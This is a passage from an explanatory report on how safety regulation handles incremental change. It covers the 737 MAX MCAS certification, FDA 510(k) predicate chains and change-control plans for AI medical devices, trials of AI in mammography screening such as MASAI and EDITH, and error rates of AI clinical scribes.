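Boeing also assumed that repeated activation of MCAS would be no worse than a single activation. In June 2016 a test pilot reported that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Participants at a meeting two days later decided that no redesign was needed to deal with false sensor readings. Boeing later told the FAA that the reasoning was in an email summary of that meeting but not in the formal certification records, where an outside reviewer might have challenged it.

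The crews on the accident flights had to deal with other problems besides a moving stabiliser. In the Lion Air aircraft, the same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and produced false speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to such a combination. It compared the two accident flights with an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely after MCAS activated. The three crews responded differently, and none behaved as Boeing had assumed. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the Lion Air crash and four times before the Ethiopian one. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that two activations were enough to make the column too heavy to move if the pilot did nothing to counter them.

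### Removal from the pilots' manual

The MCAS redesign won approval at about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016. At 11.16 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

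Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training, and describing new systems in the manual could have put that promise at risk. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave Congress a different reason for leaving MCAS out, saying that manuals should contain only what pilots need to fly the aircraft. That would be a reason to omit a system whose failures required nothing of the pilot, but Boeing's safety argument for MCAS relied on pilots to stop a false activation, and most of them had no way of knowing that the system existed. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS either, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the board could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

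### Disputed findings and reform

Teal, Boeing's chief engineer, told the House committee's staff that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it. He lacked information about the system he was approving, whereas Railtrack's auditors had not been trained to judge the work they audited. He maintained that the aircraft was safe as designed because Boeing had followed the certification process.

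Boeing also denied the charge of concealment. In a September 2020 letter, its lawyers wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence, and conceded that it was hard to know whether the omissions were deliberate. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called the findings "partisan". That criticism is strongest against the passages on Boeing's motives. The finding that the safety analysis was outdated does not depend on the Democratic staff's word, since the international panel had reported it a year earlier.

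An FAA draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on treating the MAX as a derivative, although it asked the FAA to recheck compliance with several other rules. It concluded that complying with every regulation does not guarantee that a complex aircraft is safe.

The FAA's later review of the aircraft (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS uses both sensors.

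When the House findings came out, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said he would soon propose a law to reform certification, according to Raw Story's *US House probe of 737 MAX finds 'disturbing pattern' of Boeing failures* (2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical new design features. The Act kept derivative certification, but directed the FAA to work with foreign regulators on how they approve changed aircraft.

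## AI medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI medical devices by comparison with an earlier product, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Boeing used its own earlier product, but a device maker may choose a competitor's, which the FDA may also have cleared by comparison with something older. The procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the law on medical devices.

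### How the 510(k) route works

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by risk, and *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes how each is reviewed. Makers can sell most class I devices, the least risky, without prior review. Most class III devices, which are high-risk or novel, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show directly, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Class II devices fall in between, and most go through the 510(k) process.

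The maker picks a predicate device, a legally marketed device to which the FDA will compare the new one, and must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ as long as the differences raise no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The evidence is mainly measurements comparing the two devices' performance. Only 10 to 15 per cent of submissions include any clinical data, according to Hines and colleagues. If the FDA finds the devices substantially equivalent, it clears the new one for a stated indication, meaning the condition and patients for which the maker may market it. The cleared device can then serve as the predicate for another one.

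The FDA has sometimes interpreted "same intended use" very broadly. The company ReGen ran a two-year randomised trial of a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage and found no benefit on any of the three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied under 510(k), claiming that the implant was a surgical mesh, like the patches surgeons use to repair hernias. The FDA refused twice and cleared the third application in December 2008, although one of its reviewers had pointed out that none of the predicate meshes went into a weight-bearing joint. In a preliminary report the following year, the agency criticised its own handling of the case and described intense pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

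If a device has no suitable predicate but its risk is not high enough to require premarket approval, the maker can ask for De Novo review. The maker must then demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, as *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains, whereas 510(k) lets gaps in the evidence pass from one device to the next. A device that the FDA authorises through De Novo can become the first predicate in a new chain. The direct evidence is then about that first device, and each later maker argues only that its product resembles the one before.

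### From a drug test to a cancer test

Hines and colleagues traced one such chain. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, a kit that used an algorithm to test for illicit drugs. In 2005 the kit served as the predicate for the BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software, which helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's blood test results to a database of results from people with these disorders. In 2008 the BioPlex software served as the predicate for the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test. For patients whose cancer has spread from an unknown site, this test measures gene activity in the tumour and compares the pattern with those of 15 common tumours.

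All three products use a computer program to compare a sample with a database, so by that description very little changed at either step, but the medical question changed completely. Evidence that a program can recognise drugs does not show whether gene activity reveals where a tumour began, and a wrong answer about a tumour could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

Hines and colleagues call this "predicate creep", where a series of comparisons ends in a device quite unlike the first predicate. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses, so the chain shows what the rules allowed but not how often it happens. The cancer test may still have been accurate. A 510(k) submission can include its own performance data, and the list of predicates does not show how much the FDA knew about the test's results on real tumours.

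### The machine-learning devices of 2024

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, using the agency's public summaries. All were class II, and about three-quarters were for radiology. The FDA cleared 159 of them (94.6 per cent) through 510(k) and authorised the other nine through De Novo. The median review took 151 days under 510(k) and 372 under De Novo, which gives makers a good reason to look for a predicate.

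The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain of predicates would grow by four or five devices in a decade. The 2024 devices relied on 141 different main predicates, of which 50 (35 per cent) did not use machine learning. Comparing a machine-learning device with a conventional program can be reasonable if both do the same job, but the older program's record will provide little evidence about faults specific to machine learning, such as a loss of accuracy on images unlike the training data.

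Only 49 of the 168 summaries (29.2 per cent) reported both sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the device detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the device correctly rules out. These measures do not suit every device, since software that sharpens images, for example, makes no diagnosis. The lack of information about test patients is harder to excuse. Fewer than half of the summaries gave the patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 15.5 per cent gave race or ethnicity. These figures measure only what a hospital can find out, because the FDA's reviewers see far more than the agency publishes.

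Most devices in these chains seem to differ only slightly from their predicates. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looked at 24 intensive-care devices that had gone through 510(k). The typical change was small, such as a better algorithm or an extra type of input data, but three devices had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and kinds of image. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to analyse the summaries of 1,227 AI devices. The model classified 30 per cent as mentioning a change from the predicate in intended use, indication, target condition or patients. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with the model on this item only 70 per cent of the time, so the true share could be quite different.

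### The ancestry of a surgical robot

A chain can also branch, because a maker may cite several predicates at once. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) examines the da Vinci Si, a robot for keyhole surgery that the FDA cleared in 2009. The robot is not an AI device, since a surgeon controls its arms.

Public records often omit the technical details needed to compare a device with its ancestors, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg used the FDA's product codes. Each code covers a group of devices with the same intended use and similar technology, so a new code in the ancestry suggests an important change. For the da Vinci Si surgical robot, they found 50 ancestors and relatives under 15 codes, including a surgical sponge and a tissue-freezing instrument from 1981. Most of the earlier devices did one or two jobs each, and the da Vinci Si combined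 their functions in a single machine.

The method is quick but rough. Lefkovich and Rothenberg could not tell whether a code had changed for technical or administrative reasons. A robot with many parts will also have more predicates than a program that reads X-rays, and the FDA has revised its review of surgical robots since 2009.

Combining features of existing devices caused harm in the case of the ASR XL, a metal hip implant, as combining features did with the 737 MAX. The implant's maker combined features of three existing devices. Because each had a record of safety, the new implant went on sale without clinical testing. It shed particles inside patients, and the maker had to recall it.

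### Marketing and use beyond the clearance

A device can also be promoted for uses beyond its clearance without any change to the product. Almarie and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that nearly one-fifth of AI devices on the US market were described as having capabilities outside their cleared indications. For example, a maker might have clearance for a program that moves urgent brain scans to the top of a radiologist's queue, but advertise it as a program that diagnoses strokes. A hospital that believed the advertisement would use the program for a purpose for which nobody had reviewed the evidence. The review counted only claims about devices, so it does not show how many hospitals used them in this way.

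Some clearances are so broad that a hospital can put a device to a new use within the cleared indication. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that when a device has a general indication, the maker generally does not provide information on how it performs in specific clinical tasks. A radiologist could therefore use software with a general clearance for improving scans to look for very small tumours, even though no one had tested whether the software preserves them in the image. Some decision-support software is exempt from device review, so it has no cleared indication that a new use could exceed.

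### When a change needs a new submission

After a device is cleared, its maker initially decides whether a change requires a new submission to the FDA. US regulations require a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Otherwise the maker records its reasoning and releases the new version. The FDA learns of a mistaken decision only if it inspects the records or something goes wrong.

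In guidance from 2017, the FDA asks makers to compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then. This is stricter than the practice at Alaska Airlines, which judged each new greasing interval against the previous one. But each new clearance resets the comparison, so a maker that submits each large change separately never has to show how much the device has changed since the first cleared version.

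If a maker retrains its AI system often, filing a new submission each time would be slow. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get permission for changes in advance. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, a plan should have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the listed changes without another submission.

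A plan for software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might, for instance, allow retraining on images from new scanner models, provided the software misses no more cases than before on a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer could not use the plan to make the software detect a second disease.

The limits are clearest in FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft covering all kinds of device. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, a modified device must stay within its intended use and indications and, if the FDA cleared it through 510(k), remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The maker has to describe each change in enough detail to test it beforehand. Changes that need new clinical data or bring in a new patient population generally do not qualify.

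Some lawyers think these FDA limits are too strict. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) argues that Congress created the plans as an alternative to the supplements that makers file for devices with premarket approval. Supplements can cover major changes and new intended uses, so on this reading a plan should be able to as well, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The argument has some force for devices that already have direct clinical evidence, but it would be harder to accept for a 510(k) device, because a new intended use would remove the basis for comparing it with the predicate.

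So far few makers have used the plans. Almarie and colleagues found a plan in 28 of the 168 summaries from 2024 (16.7 per cent), and suggest that makers were unsure how to apply the new rules. Timing is probably part of the reason, because the FDA issued the first final version of its guidance for AI devices on 4 December 2024, when the year's clearances were almost complete.

### The AI Airlock exercise

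British law does not yet formally provide for PCCPs, although the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports their use. On 11 February 2026, the MHRA held a workshop to try PCCPs on three real products, as part of AI Airlock, its programme for working out how device rules should apply to AI. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, published by the MHRA, reports the opinions of delegates from industry, the NHS, regulators and universities, and is not MHRA policy. The workshop was a discussion and produced no measurements.

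The delegates tested a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. The first step is to check whether the intended purpose has changed, the second is to identify what has changed in the product or model, and the last is to determine the effect and how the regulator should respond. The delegates agreed that extending a device from adults to children would probably be significant, and most thought the same about extending it from professional to lay users. They did not think the size of a technical change was a reliable guide to its significance. For example, a new screen layout may need little programming but still change how a clinician reads the result.

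DeepX AI's Dermosight helps pharmacies assess skin lesions for possible cancer, but British datasets contain too few images of darker skin. Delegates supported, in principle, a plan that would let the company retrain the software to correct a known weakness, within performance limits fixed in advance. NHS Safe Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise patient records. Delegates thought a plan could cover small refinements to the model's instructions, but in most cases not a switch to a new version of the model. The tool can produce different summaries of the same record, so its makers cannot test it by repeating an old test and looking for the same answer.

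The third product, Eye2Gene, is still a research tool. It analyses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify patients with inherited eye disease, and its developers expect to add more genes over time. A fixed test set would gradually stop representing the patients the tool is meant for. If the developers update the test set, however, they change the standard for comparing versions.

Delegates strongly agreed that regulators should explicitly consider cumulative change, but they could not say how much change turns a device into a new product. They wanted each plan to track successive updates against stated performance measures and to set the point at which the updates' combined effect requires a new assessment. They also suggested treating a decline in the quality of human oversight as a change that someone has to manage. Under such a rule, the general practice that moved its doctors'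 review from the morning to the evening would have had to report a change.

### Whether long chains cause harm

Recalls are the most obvious measure of harm, though an imperfect one. The newest study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent), with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one.

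That threefold difference shrinks after accounting for other features. Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7 per cent chance with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely. Devices whose public documents did not say whether a study existed had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of devices with a study, but the data were compatible with 0.84 to 3.52 times. Physical equipment mattered more, with makers recalling 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent of software-only devices.

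An earlier study found a stronger link between missing evidence and recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events affecting 60 of them, with 43.4 per cent of the events coming within a year of clearance. The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it. Lee and colleagues adjusted for fewer differences between devices than Ren and colleagues did, and neither study measured the length of the predicate chain. Both could also miss faults that a maker corrected in an ordinary update rather than a recall.

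Li and colleagues came closer to testing predicate creep by analysing the time until a device's first adverse-event report. At any given time, devices whose main predicate had been recalled were about six times as likely as others to have a first report. Devices with clinical testing were less than half as likely as those without. Changes in intended use or patients showed no clear link to first reports. This doesn't show that such changes are safe under the 510(k) route, because the language model's errors in identifying them could have hidden a real effect. The result for recalled predicates is also hard to interpret, because a device and its predicate are often similar, and heavily used devices generate more reports. Li and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

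None of this shows that a long chain is dangerous in itself. If a company adapts proven fracture-detection software to a new scanner, a full clinical trial would take years and probably tell doctors little more than tests on a well-chosen set of images. Lefkovich and Rothenberg point out that without some predicate creep, makers could use 510(k) only for exact copies. They add that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, although their table lists 24 recalls of the Si model in the FDA's middle category of seriousness.

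The defence works best when someone checks the new device's performance directly at each step. If the tests allow every device to be slightly worse than its predicate, the losses can add up, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. A low rate of product recalls would not rule this out, since a device can work as designed and still help patients less than the one it replaced.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that the FDA publish a complete map of predicates with their product codes, and use it to find devices that differ sharply from their predecessors. The FDA could ask for more evidence for those devices, such as a small clinical trial, but not for devices with the usual small changes. The Pathwork test would be an obvious candidate for the extra evidence. A map based on codes might still miss a device that had become just as different through many small changes under the same code.

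## Computer reading of mammograms

Radiologists have twice brought in computers to help read mammograms, the breast X-rays that healthy women have every year or every few years to catch cancer early. From the late 1990s, American clinics used software that marked suspicious spots, and its use spread before the largest studies of its accuracy appeared. Newer AI systems came into European screening more slowly, and a Swedish team tested one in a randomised trial that took almost five years.

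Fewer than 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, so readers spend most of their time on normal images. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram. Britain, Sweden and Germany have two, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements.

### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998 as a second look. A radiologist read the images unaided, then switched on the software's marks and decided whether any marked spot needed further tests. Several early studies followed this sequence and counted the additional cancers found using the marks. But a radiologist who knows that software will check the images may search less carefully the first time, and this count would not reveal any cancers missed as a result.

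In 2001 radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. The following year Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, increased its payments for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The higher payment changed neither the software nor its intended use, so it gave the FDA no reason to review either. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) states that CAD spread rapidly despite limited and conflicting data on its clinical effect.

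Fenton had already led a study of CAD in ordinary clinics, which covered 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which used the software, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* (2007). Fenton, Taplin, Carney and colleagues (2007) found that radiologists detected 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before their facility introduced CAD and 4.20 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also sent more women for biopsies with CAD. On a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, readings scored 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

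A study led by Lehman (2015) dealt with two possible objections to these findings, that the radiologists were new to CAD and that many of the images were on film. Her team used 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, all digital, and got much the same results after excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, and specificity was almost identical. Among 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower when they used CAD. The clinics had not assigned women at random, so some of these differences may reflect who was screened where, but the study would probably have detected a large benefit. In a commentary reprinted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying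 for CAD, 13 years after it had raised the payment.

By then, wide adoption of CAD had made it harder to find out whether the software worked, because there was little unaided reading left to study. In the registries that Lehman's team used, CAD was part of 83 per cent of screening by 2012. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it typically used it for 93 per cent of their readings.

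### From marking images to replacing a reader

In countries where two people read each mammogram, software could replace one of them. English researchers tested this with the older technology in a randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by two readers, by one reader with CAD, or in both ways. One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers did, but the NHS kept its second reader.

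The newer systems learn from large collections of mammograms and can score a whole examination for its risk of cancer. Researchers began by running them on stored images. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) used an AI system to score the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancer was found between screening rounds. More recently, a team tested a Google system on 115,973 scans from five NHS services. Imperial College London reports that the scans dated from 2015–16 and had 39 months of follow-up.

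Testing AI on old mammograms spares researchers years of waiting, because they already know which women later developed cancer. But like a silent phase, a test on stored images cannot show how radiologists would respond to the AI's output.

Prospective studies then tested AI in several roles. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, it worked as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this combination did better than conventional reading. But adding a third reader saves no labour, and screening programmes want AI mainly because radiologists are in short supply. A programme can save labour by using AI for triage, so that only high-risk images get two human readers, or by replacing the second reader with AI for every image. Some researchers have proposed letting AI clear the lowest-risk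 images without human review.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

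The researchers thought radiologists might find fewer cancers with one reader removed, so they set a safety limit in advance. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI group had to detect more than three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with five in the existing programme. This limit was loose, since detection could have fallen by more than a third without crossing it. Detection in the first 80,033 women was well above the limit and slightly higher than with two readers, so the researchers let the trial continue (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

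| Analysis | Measure | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early safety check, first 80,033 women | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| All women, at screening | Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| All women, after follow-up | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| All women, after follow-up | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| All women, after follow-up | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

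*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. False positives did not rise significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the early safety check, radiologists called back 2.2 per cent of women in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) had set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent, which allowed AI-supported screening up to 20 per cent more interval cancers than the usual reading. They found 12 per cent fewer, with statistical uncertainty ranging from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more,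 so the result narrowly met the margin.

MASAI showed that AI-supported reading was not much worse than two readers on the rate of breast cancer diagnosis in the years after screening, and it may have been better. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in those years, which overstates the evidence because a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

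The trial also removed one reader from most examinations and, at the same time, gave the remaining reader a risk score and marks on the image. The result applies only to these changes together, so a clinic that drops its second reader and switches off the marks cannot cite it as support.

### Why interval cancers matter

When a reader misses a cancer, the screening record shows a normal result. With two readers, a programme can at least count how often one spots a cancer the other missed. If it removes one reader, it can no longer make this count, much as the general practice's error log shrank when doctors read only a tenth of the replies. The missed cancers are found later, when a woman notices a lump or has other symptoms.

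The detection rate cannot replace this measure, because it can rise without helping anyone. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding more of them raises the rate while exposing women to unnecessary treatment. In Lehman's study, readings with CAD found more cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but no more cancers overall. Sensitivity has the same weakness, since every additional cancer found at screening raises it.

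In MASAI, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only 0.21 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may have helped the women, or the cancers may have been harmless. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of cancers found at the next screening round would help show which explanation is right.

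Interval cancers are an imperfect measure too, because some of these tumours were invisible or absent at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 cases (31 per cent). If that share held in Sweden, two readers would have missed about 0.55 visible cancers per 1,000 women. MASAI's 20 per cent margin allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000, so AI-supported reading could have missed over 60 per cent more visible cancers and stayed within the margin, though nothing suggests that this happened.

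Counting interval cancers takes years because researchers have to wait for most of the gap between screening rounds, which is about two years in Sweden and three in Britain. They also need very large trials because interval cancers are rare. The rates in MASAI correspond to roughly 175 among more than 100,000 women. The first women joined that trial in April 2021, and its interval cancer result appeared in January 2026.

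Software is updated faster than trials can test it. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored images from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about 45 per cent with both versions. These results are reassuring about the update, but the images were old, and a clinic that installs version 2.1 today has no trial result for that version.

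### Programmes that moved before the result

Some European programmes began using AI before MASAI's results were available. In late 2021, before any trial had counted interval cancers, Denmark's capital region began having one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms that AI rated as low-risk. After the change, radiologists detected 17 per cent more cancers and did 34 per cent less reading than before. Because the whole region switched at about the same time, other changes between the two periods could explain part of the difference.

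Germany took a smaller step, keeping both of the independent radiologists its national screening programme requires. The PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed several hundred thousand women in that programme. Radiologists could choose whether to use an AI-supported viewer, which labelled some examinations as normal and warned them if they were about to pass an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious. They found about 18 per cent more cancers with AI than without it, and a larger share of the women they recalled turned out to have cancer.

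PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen to use the viewer for particular kinds of cases. Its results still suggest that AI can help two readers in everyday work. The study provides no direct evidence about removing one of them, and the German programme did not use it to do so.

### Britain's EDITH trial

Britain has kept two readers while it runs the EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) trial. When the government announced the trial in February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would start that April. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reported that recruitment had begun by November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites.

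The trial is to include 660,000 women and compare three arrangements, according to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). In the first group, two people read the images, as usual. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores the images first, then one person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two people read the rest. Disagreements and images with very high AI scores go to arbitration. The researchers randomise whole clinic days rather than individual women. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random.

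The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) states that "at least two human experts" will make final decisions about cancer detection, but also that one expert will check the low-likelihood images. If that expert sees nothing suspicious and the AI flags nothing, the published design does not mention a second person. The promise of two experts seems to hold for women whose images go to arbitration, but not for most of those who get the all-clear.

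Here too, the researchers plan to do the main analysis, of cancers detected and women recalled, before they have the most important result, the number of interval cancers. If the last woman joins in November 2028, as planned, her three years of follow-up will end in November 2031. Ministers may therefore have to choose between waiting for that result and adopting AI based on better detection figures and interval-cancer evidence from Sweden, where women are screened more often.

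Staffing could make an early decision difficult to reverse. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC, in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, that over 20 per cent of breast radiologists are expected to retire by 2030. If the NHS dropped the second reader in 2029, did not replace the radiologists who left, and then found that the 2031 figures were bad, it might not have enough people to bring back double reading.

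### Clearing images with no human reader

MASAI supports one step, having a single radiologist read lower-scoring images with AI support while two still read those with the top score. It does not show that AI can replace the second reader on high-risk images, which EDITH is testing, or that another company's product would do as well. Neither trial allows AI to clear an image alone.

In the Norwegian comparison, version 1.7 gave a score below 10 to 12.9 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If a programme had let the software clear every image with a score below 10 by itself, about one in eight of the women with these cancers would have wrongly been given the all-clear, or about one in fifteen with version 2.1. A cautious programme would let AI clear only the lowest scores, where there should be fewer cancers, but it would still need to know how many cancers those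 images contained.

Programmes in which a single radiologist reads the low-scoring images can begin to count the cancers that AI would miss if it worked alone. Each cancer the radiologist spots in these images is one of them, and the programme learns of it within weeks. The count is likely to be too low, because a radiologist who has seen a low score may look less carefully. Once nobody reads these images, the programme loses this early warning and has to wait for interval cancers to appear.

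## AI scribes that move from notes to clinical advice

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The mammogram software had to pass device review before going on sale, but a hospital can adopt a scribe as office software without any regulator examining its accuracy. Makers have since added functions closer to medical decisions, such as suggesting a diagnosis. Regulators disagree about which functions make a scribe a medical device rather than a clerical tool.

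### From speech to the patient's record

A microphone, sometimes a smartphone's, records the conversation. Speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a large language model condenses the transcript into a note. The doctor is supposed to correct the note before it goes into the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists further functions, including drafting letters, linking what was said to clinical codes (standard labels for conditions and treatments) and suggesting referrals.

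Errors can enter at every stage. According to BMJ's *AI scribes*, experts worry that when the software compresses the recording, it discards sounds it treats as inessential. NHS England warns that accents and speech disorders can reduce accuracy, and that a scribe may record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. The language model can also invent things, and Ben Jeeves, a chief clinical information officer, gives the example of a test result that nobody discussed.

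Suppose the general practice with the prescription tool also buys a scribe. A patient comes in about her knee and mentions that her lips swelled after she took her blood pressure tablets, which can be a sign of a dangerous reaction. The scribe leaves the swelling out of its note. The doctor reads the note between appointments, sees an accurate account of the knee, and approves it. A month later the patient requests more tablets, and the prescription tool finds nothing in her record against them and drafts an approval. The doctor checking the draft has no reason to object, because it agrees with the record. An omission like this is harder to catch than an invented finding, because the note contains no false sentence that someone might recognise as wrong.

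### Time savings and error counts

Trials of scribes have mostly tested whether they save time. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 American doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla's scribe cut the time spent on each note by 9.5 per cent relative to the usual method, while Microsoft's made no clear difference. Doctors using the scribes reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial relied on doctors to notice the errors, so it could not count the ones they missed.

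In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written from transcripts. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and judged 44 per cent of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. At these rates, ten notes of 30 sentences each would contain about four invented sentences, two of them serious. The omission rate was 3.45 per cent.

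These are error rates before any doctor's review, averaged over a series of experimental set-ups, so they do not describe a particular product in use. The team worked for Tortus, which makes a scribe. They started from transcripts, so the rates also exclude speech recognition mistakes.

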